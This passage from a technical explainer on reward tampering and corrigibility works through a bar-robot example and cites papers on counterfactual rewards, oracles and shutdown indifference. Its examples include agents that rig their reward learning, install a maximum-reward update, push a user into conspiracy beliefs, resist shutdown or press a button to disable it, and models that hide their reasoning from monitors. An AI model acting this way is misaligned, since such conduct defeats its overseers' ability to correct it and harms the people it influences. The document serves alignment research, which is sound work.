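Since the expected rewards match, an agent with the substitute process behaves exactly like the original agent. The child still asks the nearer parent, and the chess player still swaps. The theorem connects the two definitions, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the mother's answer to count.

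Being uninfluenceable also doesn't guarantee a good goal. According to *reward function learning the learning process*, "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is "ask the infant". So is any process that never learns anything. The marker reward is an example if the designers treat it as a fixed goal, "drinks for people with wristbands are good", and not as a way of learning about each customer. The robot behaves the same way under both descriptions, but the process is uninfluenceable under the first and riggable under the second. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the combined reward function whether the process behind it is riggable.

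A reader's comment on *learning and manipulating learning* calls the mathematical approach a probable dead end for this reason. The comment imagines a fixed reward for how much a human teacher smiles. The agent can't change which reward applies, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is sound but limited. Uninfluenceability stops an agent from choosing its goal, but it doesn't stop the agent from pursuing a bad goal that was fixed from the start.

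### When people can change the process

The main practical limit, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, is that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it is running, because the agent's actions affect what the humans decide. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct.

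Everitt and colleagues call the same problem *feedback tampering*. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

Less drastic influence would often be enough, since people's answers are easy to shift. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Booth, 2025) tested whether training and interface design could change the preferences people express without trying to change what they value. Every type of intervention had a significant effect for at least one of the preference models tested. The aim was to make the data more accurate, but an agent that chose how to phrase its questions to the manager could use some of the same methods.

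Poor results from online learning are not by themselves evidence that the agent steered what it learned. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent in a grid world should have visited every square with tomatoes. From 1,800 comparisons that favored visiting more tomato squares over fewer, it wrongly inferred a reward for entering any tomato square, and it stayed in one of them.

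The framework also assumes there is a right reward to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the person's preferences change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the AI maximises his ratings as he gives them, it converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. According to Bob's original preferences it should never do this, but according to his new ones it always should.

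Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. For instance, scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. They use small constructed examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

Under their most cautious proposal, a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every preference the person might come to have, and if no other acceptable policy scores better under one preference without scoring worse under another. Suppose the manager could come to hold either view of what makes a drink good. Inaction, which means giving out no wristbands and serving nobody, scores −3 on both rewards because humans catch three adults without wristbands. Giving everyone a wristband scores 594 on the marker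 reward, which no policy beats, and 0 on the other. The proposal would therefore allow the robot to give everyone a wristband.

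## Rewarding what an ID check would have shown

The robot has an incentive to hand out extra wristbands, or to choose whom it asks, because its actions change what its reward depends on. The designers can remove this incentive by basing the reward on what the wristband would have shown if the robot had followed some fixed rule, regardless of what it actually did. Such a reward is called a *policy counterfactual*.

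### Three instructions about an envelope

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward written in an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody put there an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it was. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write an easy one itself. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would gain nothing, because the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

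The same method works for any learning process. The designers pick a fixed policy. For each possible environment, they work out which histories that policy would produce and which rewards the original process would have learned from them. The new process ties each environment to the resulting mixture of rewards, so it is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable. In the grid with the two parents, the comparison agent used this method with a fixed policy of walking straight to the mother.

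The fixed policy must be one under which people would still have given an answer. If the designers write the envelope's contents only because they have an agent to instruct, the envelope would have been empty without the agent.

### From a default policy to a probability

At the bar, the calculation needs a marker X, a *default policy* π₀ and a model of the environment. Armstrong and O'Rourke define it in two steps. The first step takes each possible initial state s and finds the probability that the marker would have appeared under the default policy, by adding up all the complete histories h:

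> I_X(π₀, s) = Σₕ P(h | s, π₀) × I_X(h)

The second step averages these probabilities over what the robot now believes about the initial state:

> I_Y(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × I_X(π₀, s)

Y is the event that the attendee would have had a wristband under the default policy. The drink part of the reward uses Y where the marker reward uses the actual wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's default policy is to ask everyone for ID. An adult who shows ID gets a wristband, so the first step gives 1 for adults. It gives 0 for minors. The second step is then

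> I_Y(h) = P(adult | h) × 1 + P(minor | h) × 0 = P(adult | h)

If the robot believes with probability p that the attendee is an adult, the counterfactual wristband equals p, and a drink is worth 2p − 1, as it is under the age reward. To get this result, the designers only had to name the wristband and a way of issuing it that they trust. They didn't have to write anything about age.

The default policy can be a bad way to run a bar, because the robot never follows it. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the robot would try to ask for ID when serving, which in their model means serving drinks at random. This policy scores −1 per attendee on the marker reward, while the appearance policy scores 0.50.

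### Why extra wristbands gain nothing

By Theorem 7 of Armstrong and O'Rourke, Y is unriggable no matter how riggable the marker is. The first step of the calculation uses only the default policy, not the robot's own. The second step uses the robot's beliefs about the initial state, which was fixed before the robot acted. The robot's actions affect how much it learns about that state, but by the conservation of expected evidence, they cannot change what it will believe on average.

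By Proposition 9, a robot with this reward gives wristbands and drinks to the attendees it believes to be adults, and to nobody else. The proof starts at the bar, where the robot should serve anyone it thinks is more likely than not an adult. Its decision at the entrance can't change the average of Y, but can be useful if it gives the robot information that changes whom it serves. Suppose an attendee looks adult. If the robot gives them a wristband and a human removes it, the robot learns that they are a minor and doesn't serve them. If the robot withholds the wristband and a human supplies one, the robot learns that they are an adult, but it would have served them anyway. Giving the wristband therefore provides more useful information, and is also less likely to bring a penalty.

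The proof only compares the options, but the model is small enough to work out what each is worth in points, assuming that the robot then serves as well as it can:

| First decision | Attendee looks adult | Attendee looks young |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 100/300 | −2/300 |
| Withhold it | 98/300 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −100/300 | −200/300 |

For someone who looks adult, giving a wristband beats withholding it by 2/300 of a point. Half of this advantage comes from the smaller risk of a penalty and half from the information. Under the marker reward, the robot could gain almost a whole point by giving a wristband to someone who looked young, but under this reward it loses 2/300 of a point by doing so.

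### What the robot would pay for an ID check

As under the age reward, seeing an ID is worth 1/3 of a drink's reward to the robot, so it would accept a deduction of up to that amount. The model deducts a whole point, so the robot keeps to the appearance policy, and a third of its drinks still go to minors. The designers can now fix this by lowering the deduction to 0.3. The robot then asks everybody, serves all 300 adults and serves no minors. Under the marker reward, lowering the deduction would have changed nothing, because that robot would not ask for ID even with no deduction.

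A robot that values information may also get it in ways the designers forgot to discourage. Suppose it can search an attendee's bag for a driving licence, and the reward has no deduction for doing so. Searching everyone would raise its score from 1/6 to 1/2 of a point per attendee.

Everitt and colleagues give this warning about a closely related design, the *counterfactual reward function*. They consider an agent whose reward function people can update while it works. The agent is rewarded according to the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In another version of their grid world with diamonds, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent visits. An ordinary agent uses the squares that control its reward function to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. The counterfactual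 agent's safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the reward function, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only possible reason for such an agent to influence its reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Usually this is welcome, but an agent might also forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites counterfactual evaluation as a condition that removes the incentive to tamper with the reward process. Everitt and colleagues' claim is narrower, because the incentive to gather information remains and the result depends on the assumptions. One assumption is that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the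 world. This fails if, for instance, other agents can inspect the reward function, because the agent may then want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### Choosing the default policy

Theorem 7 holds for every default policy, including useless ones. The table shows results for four defaults in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. In the table, p is the robot's belief that the attendee is an adult.

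| Default policy | Counterfactual wristband: adult | Counterfactual wristband: minor | Reward for a drink | Whom the robot serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone for ID | 1 | 0 | 2p − 1 | People it thinks are adults |
| Appearance policy | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 × (2p − 1) | People it thinks are adults |
| Wristbands for all | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 + 0.02p | Everyone |
| No wristbands | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02p − 1 | Nobody |

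If the default is to give everyone a wristband, a minor would have lost theirs only in the one case in a hundred where a human checks. The counterfactual wristband is therefore almost unrelated to age. A drink is worth at least 0.98 whoever the customer is, so the robot serves all 600 people, including the minors whom humans have just caught, whom it refused even under the marker reward. At the entrance, though, it gives wristbands to people who look adult, because its wristband decisions now affect only the penalties. Designers who watched only the entrance would think the remedy had worked.

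In the bar example, giving out no wristbands corresponds to never turning the agent on. Adults would then have wristbands only when a human supplied them, so the robot would serve nobody.

The appearance policy is a workable default. The robot serves the same people as it does with the ID default, but each drink counts for only 0.34 times as much. Since the penalties stay the same size, the robot would now accept a deduction of only about 0.12 points for an ID check.

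The best default is fairly obvious at the bar, but it is harder to choose when the marker is a person's opinion. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from what a user called Charlie wants at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. A policy counterfactual in which the chatbot says nothing would help if Charlie would have changed his mind on his own, but not if he needed therapy to do so. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story in an example, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable. Designers therefore can't work out the right default from the mathematics alone.

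The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) needs no safe reference policy. It uses counterfactual forecasts to filter the updates an agent makes from its stored experience. In the paper's experiments, it reached the best possible returns, often in settings where methods that keep the agent close to a trusted policy could not both avoid hacking and learn the best behaviour.

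### Models that agree on everything except what would have happened

The row for the appearance policy depends on how the model treats looks. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the initial state contains only the attendee's age, and looks are random. The first step of the calculation therefore draws the looks again, so an adult who looks grown-up tonight still has a 1/3 chance of looking young in the counterfactual.

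Suppose the designers instead include looks in the initial state, as a fixed fact about the person. The robot's predictions about what it can observe stay the same. But under the appearance policy, a minor who looks adult would now have had a wristband with probability 0.99, and an adult who looks young would have had one with probability 0.01. The robot will therefore serve an adult-looking customer even after an ID proves they are a minor, and refuse a young-looking customer even after an ID proves they are an adult. With the ID default, both models give the same reward, because the result of an ID check depends only on age.

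Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, studies such differences between models. Two environments are *equivalent* if a single agent cannot tell them apart by acting and observing. They are *counterfactually equivalent* if several agents, with chance turning out the same way for all of them, could not tell them apart either. His example amounts to an agent that may open one of two boxes, each containing a coin. In one environment the coins land independently, and in the other they always match. An agent that opens one box sees heads half the time in either environment. But if it sees heads, the probability that the other box would also have shown heads is 1/2 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Two agents who opened different boxes could notice this difference by comparing results.

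Armstrong also proves that for any finite number of turns, one can move all of an environment's randomness into its initial state and keep even the stronger equivalence. Moving the attendee's looks into the initial state is such a change, but it alters the reward under the appearance default. The robot can't rig Y in either model, but the designers still have to decide which one they mean.

They could not settle this decision by collecting more data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) notes that when chance affects how a system changes, several causal models can predict the same effects for every action but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper picks one model by adding an assumption about how the chance works.

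The model must also be right about ordinary facts. Suppose some minors at the concert carry forged IDs that would pass a check. Then a wristband given after an ID check no longer proves someone is an adult, and the counterfactual reward counts a minor with a good forgery as someone who should get a drink. If more than about a quarter of minors had such IDs, the robot would estimate that a young-looking attendee would probably have passed the check, so it would serve them.

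### Wristbands removed during the evening

Suppose a steward cuts the wristband off an adult who has drunk too much. A robot with the marker reward stops serving the customer, but a robot with the policy counterfactual still counts a full point for the next drink because it knows the customer is an adult. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the policy counterfactual does not suit designers who want people to control the agent through the actual marker, and they offer the causal counterfactual for that purpose.

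A larger model that included the steward could take some removals into account. If the customer had arrived drunk, the steward would have cut off the wristband under the default policy too, so the counterfactual wristband would be gone and the robot would stop serving. But if the customer is drunk because of the drinks this robot served, the default policy might not have served as many. In that case the customer would have stayed sober and kept the wristband, so the robot ignores the steward and keeps serving, even though its own serving made the correction necessary.

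Everitt and colleagues likewise say that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore an actual update if people would not have made it under the safe policy. They still see an advantage over agents that try to infer the intended reward directly from feedback, because designers must tell those agents in advance how the feedback relates to what people want. A counterfactual agent can learn how updates come about, provided that the process is the same in the actual and imagined worlds. However, this approach can require a lot of computation. To protect against ignored updates, they suggest having the agent plan as if nobody will ever change the process that sets its reward. The agent then has no reason to resist if people do change that process, so people can switch off the counterfactual when it causes trouble.

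*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) applies a similar idea to an agent with an input terminal through which people set its reward. The agent plans in an imaginary world where later changes at the terminal have no effect on its reward, so it has no direct incentive to divert resources from its job to control the terminal.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a counterfactual to make an agent accept corrections as they arrive. In one example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. Left to itself, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back to trigger more requests. Hudson lets the agent refuse at no cost, but sets its reward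 as follows:

> reward for an action = predicted value of the action if the agent refused all updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

The agent considers only this immediate reward. An agent that could refuse to shut down would have no use for the button, so the detour has a lower predicted value than the direct route. Accepting a shutdown request adds the bonus. The agent therefore walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked. The counterfactual affects only how the agent scores its actions. The request still takes effect in the actual world, which the policy counterfactual does not allow.

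Hudson proves that the new goal performs as well as the old one when outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it holds. In tests with language models, adding the idea to the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. The method does not strictly discourage an action that blocks updates without leaving the agent worse off, so the designers must ensure that any interference leaves it at least slightly worse off.

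## Rewarding only checked cases, and cancelling the gain

The policy counterfactual ignores the actual wristband, so a robot that uses it keeps serving an adult even after a steward has cut off the adult's wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe three other methods, in which the actual wristband still determines whom the robot serves at the bar. In a *causal counterfactual*, the robot is rewarded for a drink only if a human has checked the customer's ID. *Effective disbelief* makes the robot act as if a human always checks. *Corrective rewards* subtract whatever the robot stood to gain from extra wristbands when it moves from the entrance to the bar.

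### Drinks that count only after a human check

The causal counterfactual replaces the wristband in the drink reward with two rare events. A *checked adult* is an adult whose ID a human has inspected, and a *checked minor* is a minor whose ID a human has inspected. The whole reward is

> I(drink) × [I(checked adult) − I(checked minor)] − I(penalty) − I(ID request)

About 99 in 100 drinks now have no effect on the robot's reward. But unless a penalty arrives, the robot cannot tell which customers a human has checked, so it has to treat every customer as someone who may have been checked.

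The general recipe takes any marker and finds one stand-in event for its presence and another for its absence. Armstrong and O'Rourke set four conditions (their Definition 10):

1. Both stand-ins are unriggable.
2. After any history, the stand-in for a wristband is at most as probable as a wristband would be if the robot did its best to prevent one. The same holds for the bare wrist and its stand-in.
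3. Each stand-in is statistically independent of the reward attached to it.
4. The robot can never rule out both stand-ins at once.

For an attendee who looks adult, the lowest probability of a wristband that the robot can achieve is 2/300. It does this by withholding the wristband, and the remaining chance is that a human supplies one. This equals the probability of a checked adult. The lowest probability of a bare wrist it can achieve, by giving a wristband, is 1/300, which equals the probability of a checked minor. The stand-ins therefore cover exactly the cases in which the robot does not control whether the attendee ends up with a wristband.

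By the time the robot is behind the bar, it has usually seen no penalty and has four cases to handle. Each row of the table covers 300 attendees, minus those whose wristbands a human has corrected.

| What the robot has seen | Adults and minors left | P(checked adult) | P(checked minor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult, was given a wristband, still has it | 200 and 99 | 2/299 | 0 |
| Looks young, was given a wristband, still has it | 100 and 198 | 1/298 | 0 |
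| Looks adult, was refused one, has a bare wrist | 198 and 100 | 0 | 1/298 |
| Looks young, was refused one, has a bare wrist | 99 and 200 | 0 | 2/299 |

The paper's appendix misprints several of these figures. It gives 100/299 for the minors in the first row, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1, and it divides by 299 where 298 people are left. The errors don't affect the result, which depends only on which entries are zero.

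A customer with a wristband might be a checked adult but cannot be a checked minor, because the human would have removed the wristband. Serving them therefore has a small positive expected reward, and serving someone with a bare wrist has a small negative one. This is an example of Theorem 11. Once a customer is certain to have a wristband whatever the robot does next, the reward for a drink is the ordinary reward for serving a wristband wearer multiplied by a fixed positive number, such as 2/299. This scaling does not change which action is best, so the robot serves people with wristbands and refuses people without them.

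At the entrance, the drink part is worth 2/300 of a point for someone who looks adult, whether the robot gives a wristband, withholds it or asks for ID. In every case that counts, a human has already corrected any wristband error, so the robot will serve the checked adults and refuse the checked minors whatever it did at the entrance. Its decision there depends only on the penalties and the deduction for asking, so it follows the appearance policy (Proposition 12).

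The conditions are easy to break. If humans stamped the hand of everyone they checked, the robot could tell that about 594 of the 600 attendees had not been checked, and it would have no incentive either to serve or to refuse them. If the robot could call a human over to check someone who looks adult, its expected score for that person would rise from 1/300 to 1/3, so it would call a human every time.

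Stewards who cut wristbands off drunk adults also create a problem, because someone with a bare wrist may then be a checked adult. The designers would need different stand-ins. They could run a lottery at the door that locks a wristband onto one attendee in a thousand for the whole night and bars another one in a thousand from having one. If only drinks served to these people count toward the robot's reward, and locked wristbands look like ordinary ones, the robot serves anyone with a wristband and stops as soon as a steward cuts it off, because a locked one would not have come off. Handing out more wristbands doesn't change whom the lottery picks.

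### Acting as if a human always checks

Suppose an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has done. It will bet on tails at any odds, because its bets make no difference when the coin lands heads. An agent that was certain of tails would do the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this equivalence to make an agent behave as if an event Z were impossible:

> new reward = c × I(Z) + [1 − I(Z)] × old reward

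If Z is unriggable, an agent with the new reward behaves exactly like one that has the old reward and disbelieves in Z (Theorem 13). The expected new reward is c × P(Z) plus P(not Z) times the average old reward when Z does not happen. The agent can't change either probability, so it maximises that average, as a disbeliever would.

At the bar, Z is the event that no human checks the attendee, and c is 0. The robot keeps the marker reward, but only when a human checks. A robot that believed a human always checked would expect two in three adult-looking attendees to end up with a wristband and buy a drink, whatever it did at the entrance. Giving a wristband brings a penalty with probability 1/3, withholding one brings a penalty with probability 2/3, and asking for ID always loses a point. Giving is therefore worth 1/3, withholding 0, and asking −1/3. The actual robot expects a hundredth of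 these amounts, so it makes the same choice and gives the wristband. If the attendee looks young, it withholds the wristband (Proposition 14).

The proof shows that this reward differs from the causal counterfactual reward only in the deduction for asking for ID. That deduction is now 1/100 of a point on average instead of 1, because it applies only when a human checks.

The robot also acts as if a check were certain in any other decision that depends on the check. Suppose a customer offers it a bet. If a human checks the next attendee, the customer gives the robot one point, and if nobody does, the robot hands over the evening's takings. The robot should refuse, since it will lose 99 times in 100, but it accepts because nothing that happens without a check affects its score.

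### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the same device for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and the oracle values release above everything else it could get. In their design, the *counterfactual oracle*, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone with some small probability. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets 0 and its episode ends before anybody reads the answer.

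For a question about a number F, such as a share price in three months, the reward for an answer o could be

> −(F − o)² if the answer is erased, and 0 otherwise

An agent maximises the average of −(F − o)² by reporting the expected value of F. Since only erased answers count, the oracle reports the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. A persuasive answer would not increase its reward, because the reward is fixed at 0 whenever people read the answer. In the terms of Theorem 13, the oracle acts as if it believed that nobody would read its answer.

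Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When the public did see it, a company made 70 percent of its usual profit plus 60 percent of the predicted one, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for that company, the only prediction that would have been correct once published.

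Designers therefore get a prediction about a world in which they had not seen the prediction. This is useful for warnings about future dangers, because people want to read the warning and then prevent the danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that an oracle rewarded for accuracy might instead phrase its answer so that the danger comes about. The method is less useful for forecasting a company's profit if investors will act on the forecast.

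The method also needs real erasures and a way to score the erased answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could then expect them to read the second one's answer. The network learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand training examples would take about 100,000 questions.

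Later work separates the idea from this training procedure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so the oracle's influence on the actual world can't affect its reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are erased only in the imaginary world the oracle plans in, so nobody has to throw away a real answer.

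### Settling up at the change of shift

Corrective rewards treat the robot's two jobs as a change of goal. At the entrance its designers want it to maximise the wristband part of the reward, and at the bar they want it to maximise the drink part. At the moment of the change the robot receives one extra payment:

> correction = best expected total under the old reward − expected total under the new reward

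The old reward here is the entrance score, which is settled when the shift ends, and the new reward is what the robot now expects to earn from drinks. An extra wristband adds one point at the bar but lowers the correction by one point.

In the crowd of 600, the appearance policy leads to two penalties and 300 drinks. The correction is −2 − 300 = −302, the drinks add 300, and the total is −2. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, the correction is −3 − 597 = −600, the drinks add 597, and the total is −3. Giving everyone a wristband now scores one point less than the appearance policy, whereas under the marker reward it scored 296 points more.

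By Theorem 17, this works in general. An agent with this correction does what is best for its old reward until the change, and what is best for its new reward afterwards. Before the change, the agent's calculation both adds and subtracts its expected new reward, so the two terms cancel. After the change, the correction is in the past, so only the new reward affects its choices.

A correcting reward can also offset a change in the agent's behaviour when the reward function stays the same. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau applied this method in 2016 to learning agents that people sometimes interrupt. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available next, so an interruption doesn't change its estimates and the correction is zero. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually took next, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. A correction makes it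 update as if it had followed its usual policy. Neither agent has to understand how being switched off would affect its plans, so the method's success with them is little evidence about agents that do understand.

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the arrangement is not stable. The agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to protect it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full new reward, so that the agent keeps a small share ε of it. At the bar, ε must be very small. Giving a wristband to a young-looking attendee raises the expected penalty by 1/300 and the expected number of drinks by 297/300, so the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband once ε exceeds 1/297, or about a third of one percent.

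### What each robot would pay to learn an age

If an ID request loses the robot a whole point, as in the original setup, every remedy leads to the appearance policy, so an observer at the bar could not tell which reward the designers had chosen. The remedies differ in how large a deduction the robot would accept to learn an attendee's age. The last column shows what would happen if the designers lowered the deduction to 0.3.

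| Reward | Who gets a wristband at the original deduction | Largest deduction it would accept for an ID check | Drinks to minors per 600 attendees, at a deduction of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker reward | Everyone | None: it would need a payment | 297 |
| Policy counterfactual | People who look adult | 1/3 | 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | People who look adult | 1/300 | 99 |
| Effective disbelief | People who look adult | 1/3 | 0 |
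| Corrective rewards | People who look adult | 1/300 | 99 |

Under corrective rewards, the drinks cannot influence the robot at the entrance, so an ID is useful only for avoiding a penalty. The robot risks a one-point penalty one time in 300, so the ID is worth 1/300 of a point. The causal counterfactual gives the same value for a different reason. Its drinks count only when a human has already looked at the ID, and the robot gains nothing from learning what the human has already acted on. Both methods remove the motive to manipulate the wristband, but they also remove nearly all of the motive to find out how old anyone is.

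The figure for effective disbelief depends on applying the deduction only when a human checks. The robot accepts a deduction of 1/3 because checks are rare enough that the average deduction is 1/300. Its advantage comes from acting as if every mistake will be discovered. If the designers applied the deduction to every ID request, whether or not a human checked, this robot would be no more curious than the one with the causal counterfactual.

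This greatly affects deterrence. With a one-point deduction and 1 percent of cases checked, a robot with the marker reward asks everyone for ID only if the penalty exceeds 399 drinks. The threshold is 300 drinks with corrective rewards or the causal counterfactual, and 3 with effective disbelief.

Designers who want an attentive robot can still get one, but they have to reward attentiveness through the entrance reward. The causal counterfactual and corrective rewards guarantee that the drinks will not corrupt the entrance reward, but they do not improve it. If the entrance reward requires only rough guesses, the robot will go on guessing.

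### Managing the news

The methods at the bar are the survivors of a longer series, and most of the earlier ones dealt with an off-switch. In 2010 Armstrong proposed to compensate an agent for being switched from one goal to another, so that it would expect the same utility either way. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what a version of this does in a model with three steps. The agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility U_N while nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility U_S afterwards, plus a balancing payment that depends on its first action a:

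> payment(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

If U_S were too low, the agent would accept losses to keep people away from the button, and if it were too high, the agent might misbehave to make them press it. The compensating term removes this difference, so the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept any loss on its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely.

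But this formula has a loophole. Suppose the normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. An agent that builds an arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because if nobody pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads. When the coin lands tails, the arm shuts the agent down and the balancing payment gives it the full 10. The agent gains by ensuring that it is compensated for tails, even though the coin's odds haven't changed.

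Benja Fallenstein, a coauthor of the paper, has called this an infinite improbability drive, because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging its own shutdown if the event doesn't occur. By the same reasoning, an agent has a motive to remove a mechanism that would shut it down after good news, including a human's tendency to intervene. Soares and colleagues compare the flaw to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges actions by what they would be evidence of and can therefore recommend "managing the news".

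*All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's list of the proposals known to him, calls this kind of design the *evidential counterfactual*. The agent treats the probability of the event as fixed but can still change what the event is correlated with. A bar robot of this kind would care about the average reward per wristband, not the number of wristbands. If one customer in ten orders five drinks and the others order one, the average customer with a wristband orders 1.4 drinks. The robot could raise that average to 5 by giving wristbands only to the heavy drinkers.

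The causal counterfactual avoids this because it relies on rare events that the agent cannot influence and so cannot arrange to coincide with good luck. It has a different weakness, which *All the indifference designs* describes for the off-switch. In that design, a rare event can stop a button press from taking effect, and the agent plans for those cases. But people who have pressed a button and seen it fail behave differently from people who never pressed it.

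In the lottery of locked wristbands, a steward who tries and fails to cut off a locked wristband will probably fetch the manager. The robot plans for the cases in which the wristband is locked, so it expects this and has a reason to keep stewards away from its customers. The stand-in event is then no longer independent of the reward, which breaks the third condition of Definition 10. The human check at the bar satisfies that condition because the model contains nobody who could react. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* concludes that a method without this kind of counterfactual would be better, but leaves open whether one exists.

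The design that *All the indifference designs* favours changes the weights of the two rewards instead. Suppose the default for a young-looking attendee is to withhold a wristband, so that the chance of ending up with one is 1/300. Giving one raises this chance by 297/300. In the simplest form of the method, the robot must then shift 297/300 of the weight from the reward for wristbands to the reward for bare wrists. For this customer, the wristband reward has a weight of 0.01 and the bare-wrist reward a weight of 0.99, so a drink is worth 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. The robot gains nothing from giving the extra wristband, and it holds no false beliefs about the human check. However, the designers must again choose a default, as they did with the policy counterfactual, and the shifted weights can become negative or exceed 1, which may produce strange mixtures of rewards.

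### Indifferent is not the same as helpful

Soares and colleagues introduced indifference as one possible way to make an agent *corrigible*. They define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps with outside correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new agent it builds is also corrigible. For the shutdown button alone, they list five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

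The balancing term fails badly when the agent builds or programs successors. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If that takes any effort, the agent won't do it. Machines that keep running after a shutdown lower the shutdown utility, but the balancing term rises by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. Theorem 6 in their paper states that the agent prefers whichever action serves its normal goal even slightly better, however much damage that action would do after a shutdown.

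Corrective rewards have the same effect on the robot at the bar. Suppose the robot can use cheap wristbands that save 0.001 points each but fall off within the hour, before it starts serving, so that it can't sell any drinks. The correction makes up for all 300 lost drinks, so the robot uses the cheap wristbands to save 0.3 points. If it kept 1/300 of the drink reward, the 300 drinks would be worth one point to it at the entrance, and it would choose the wristbands that last. The tiny share that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for stability therefore also gives the robot some reason to care about its next job.

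Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version, which relies on a rare event, does not neglect successors in this way. They object that it makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles, like the bet over the evening's takings. They thought counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but they were less hopeful about its neglect of successors, because the compensation that causes this neglect is central to the method. Compensation makes the agent behave exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button, so it cannot also put effort into preparing for the press. To make it prepare, someone would have to decide how much effort the preparation deserves.

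Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim otherwise, and they hope for further work on agents that actively help people to guide them.

### Beside the newer shutdown proposals

Several recent proposals still aim to give an agent no stake in whether its off-switch is used, but they drop the compensating rewards. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent prefers better runs to worse ones of the same length, but has no preference between a long run and a short one. Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, leads to *Neutrality+*, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. If blocking the off-switch would make things slightly worse at every length, the agent has no reason to block it, because the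 only benefit would be a better chance of a long run.

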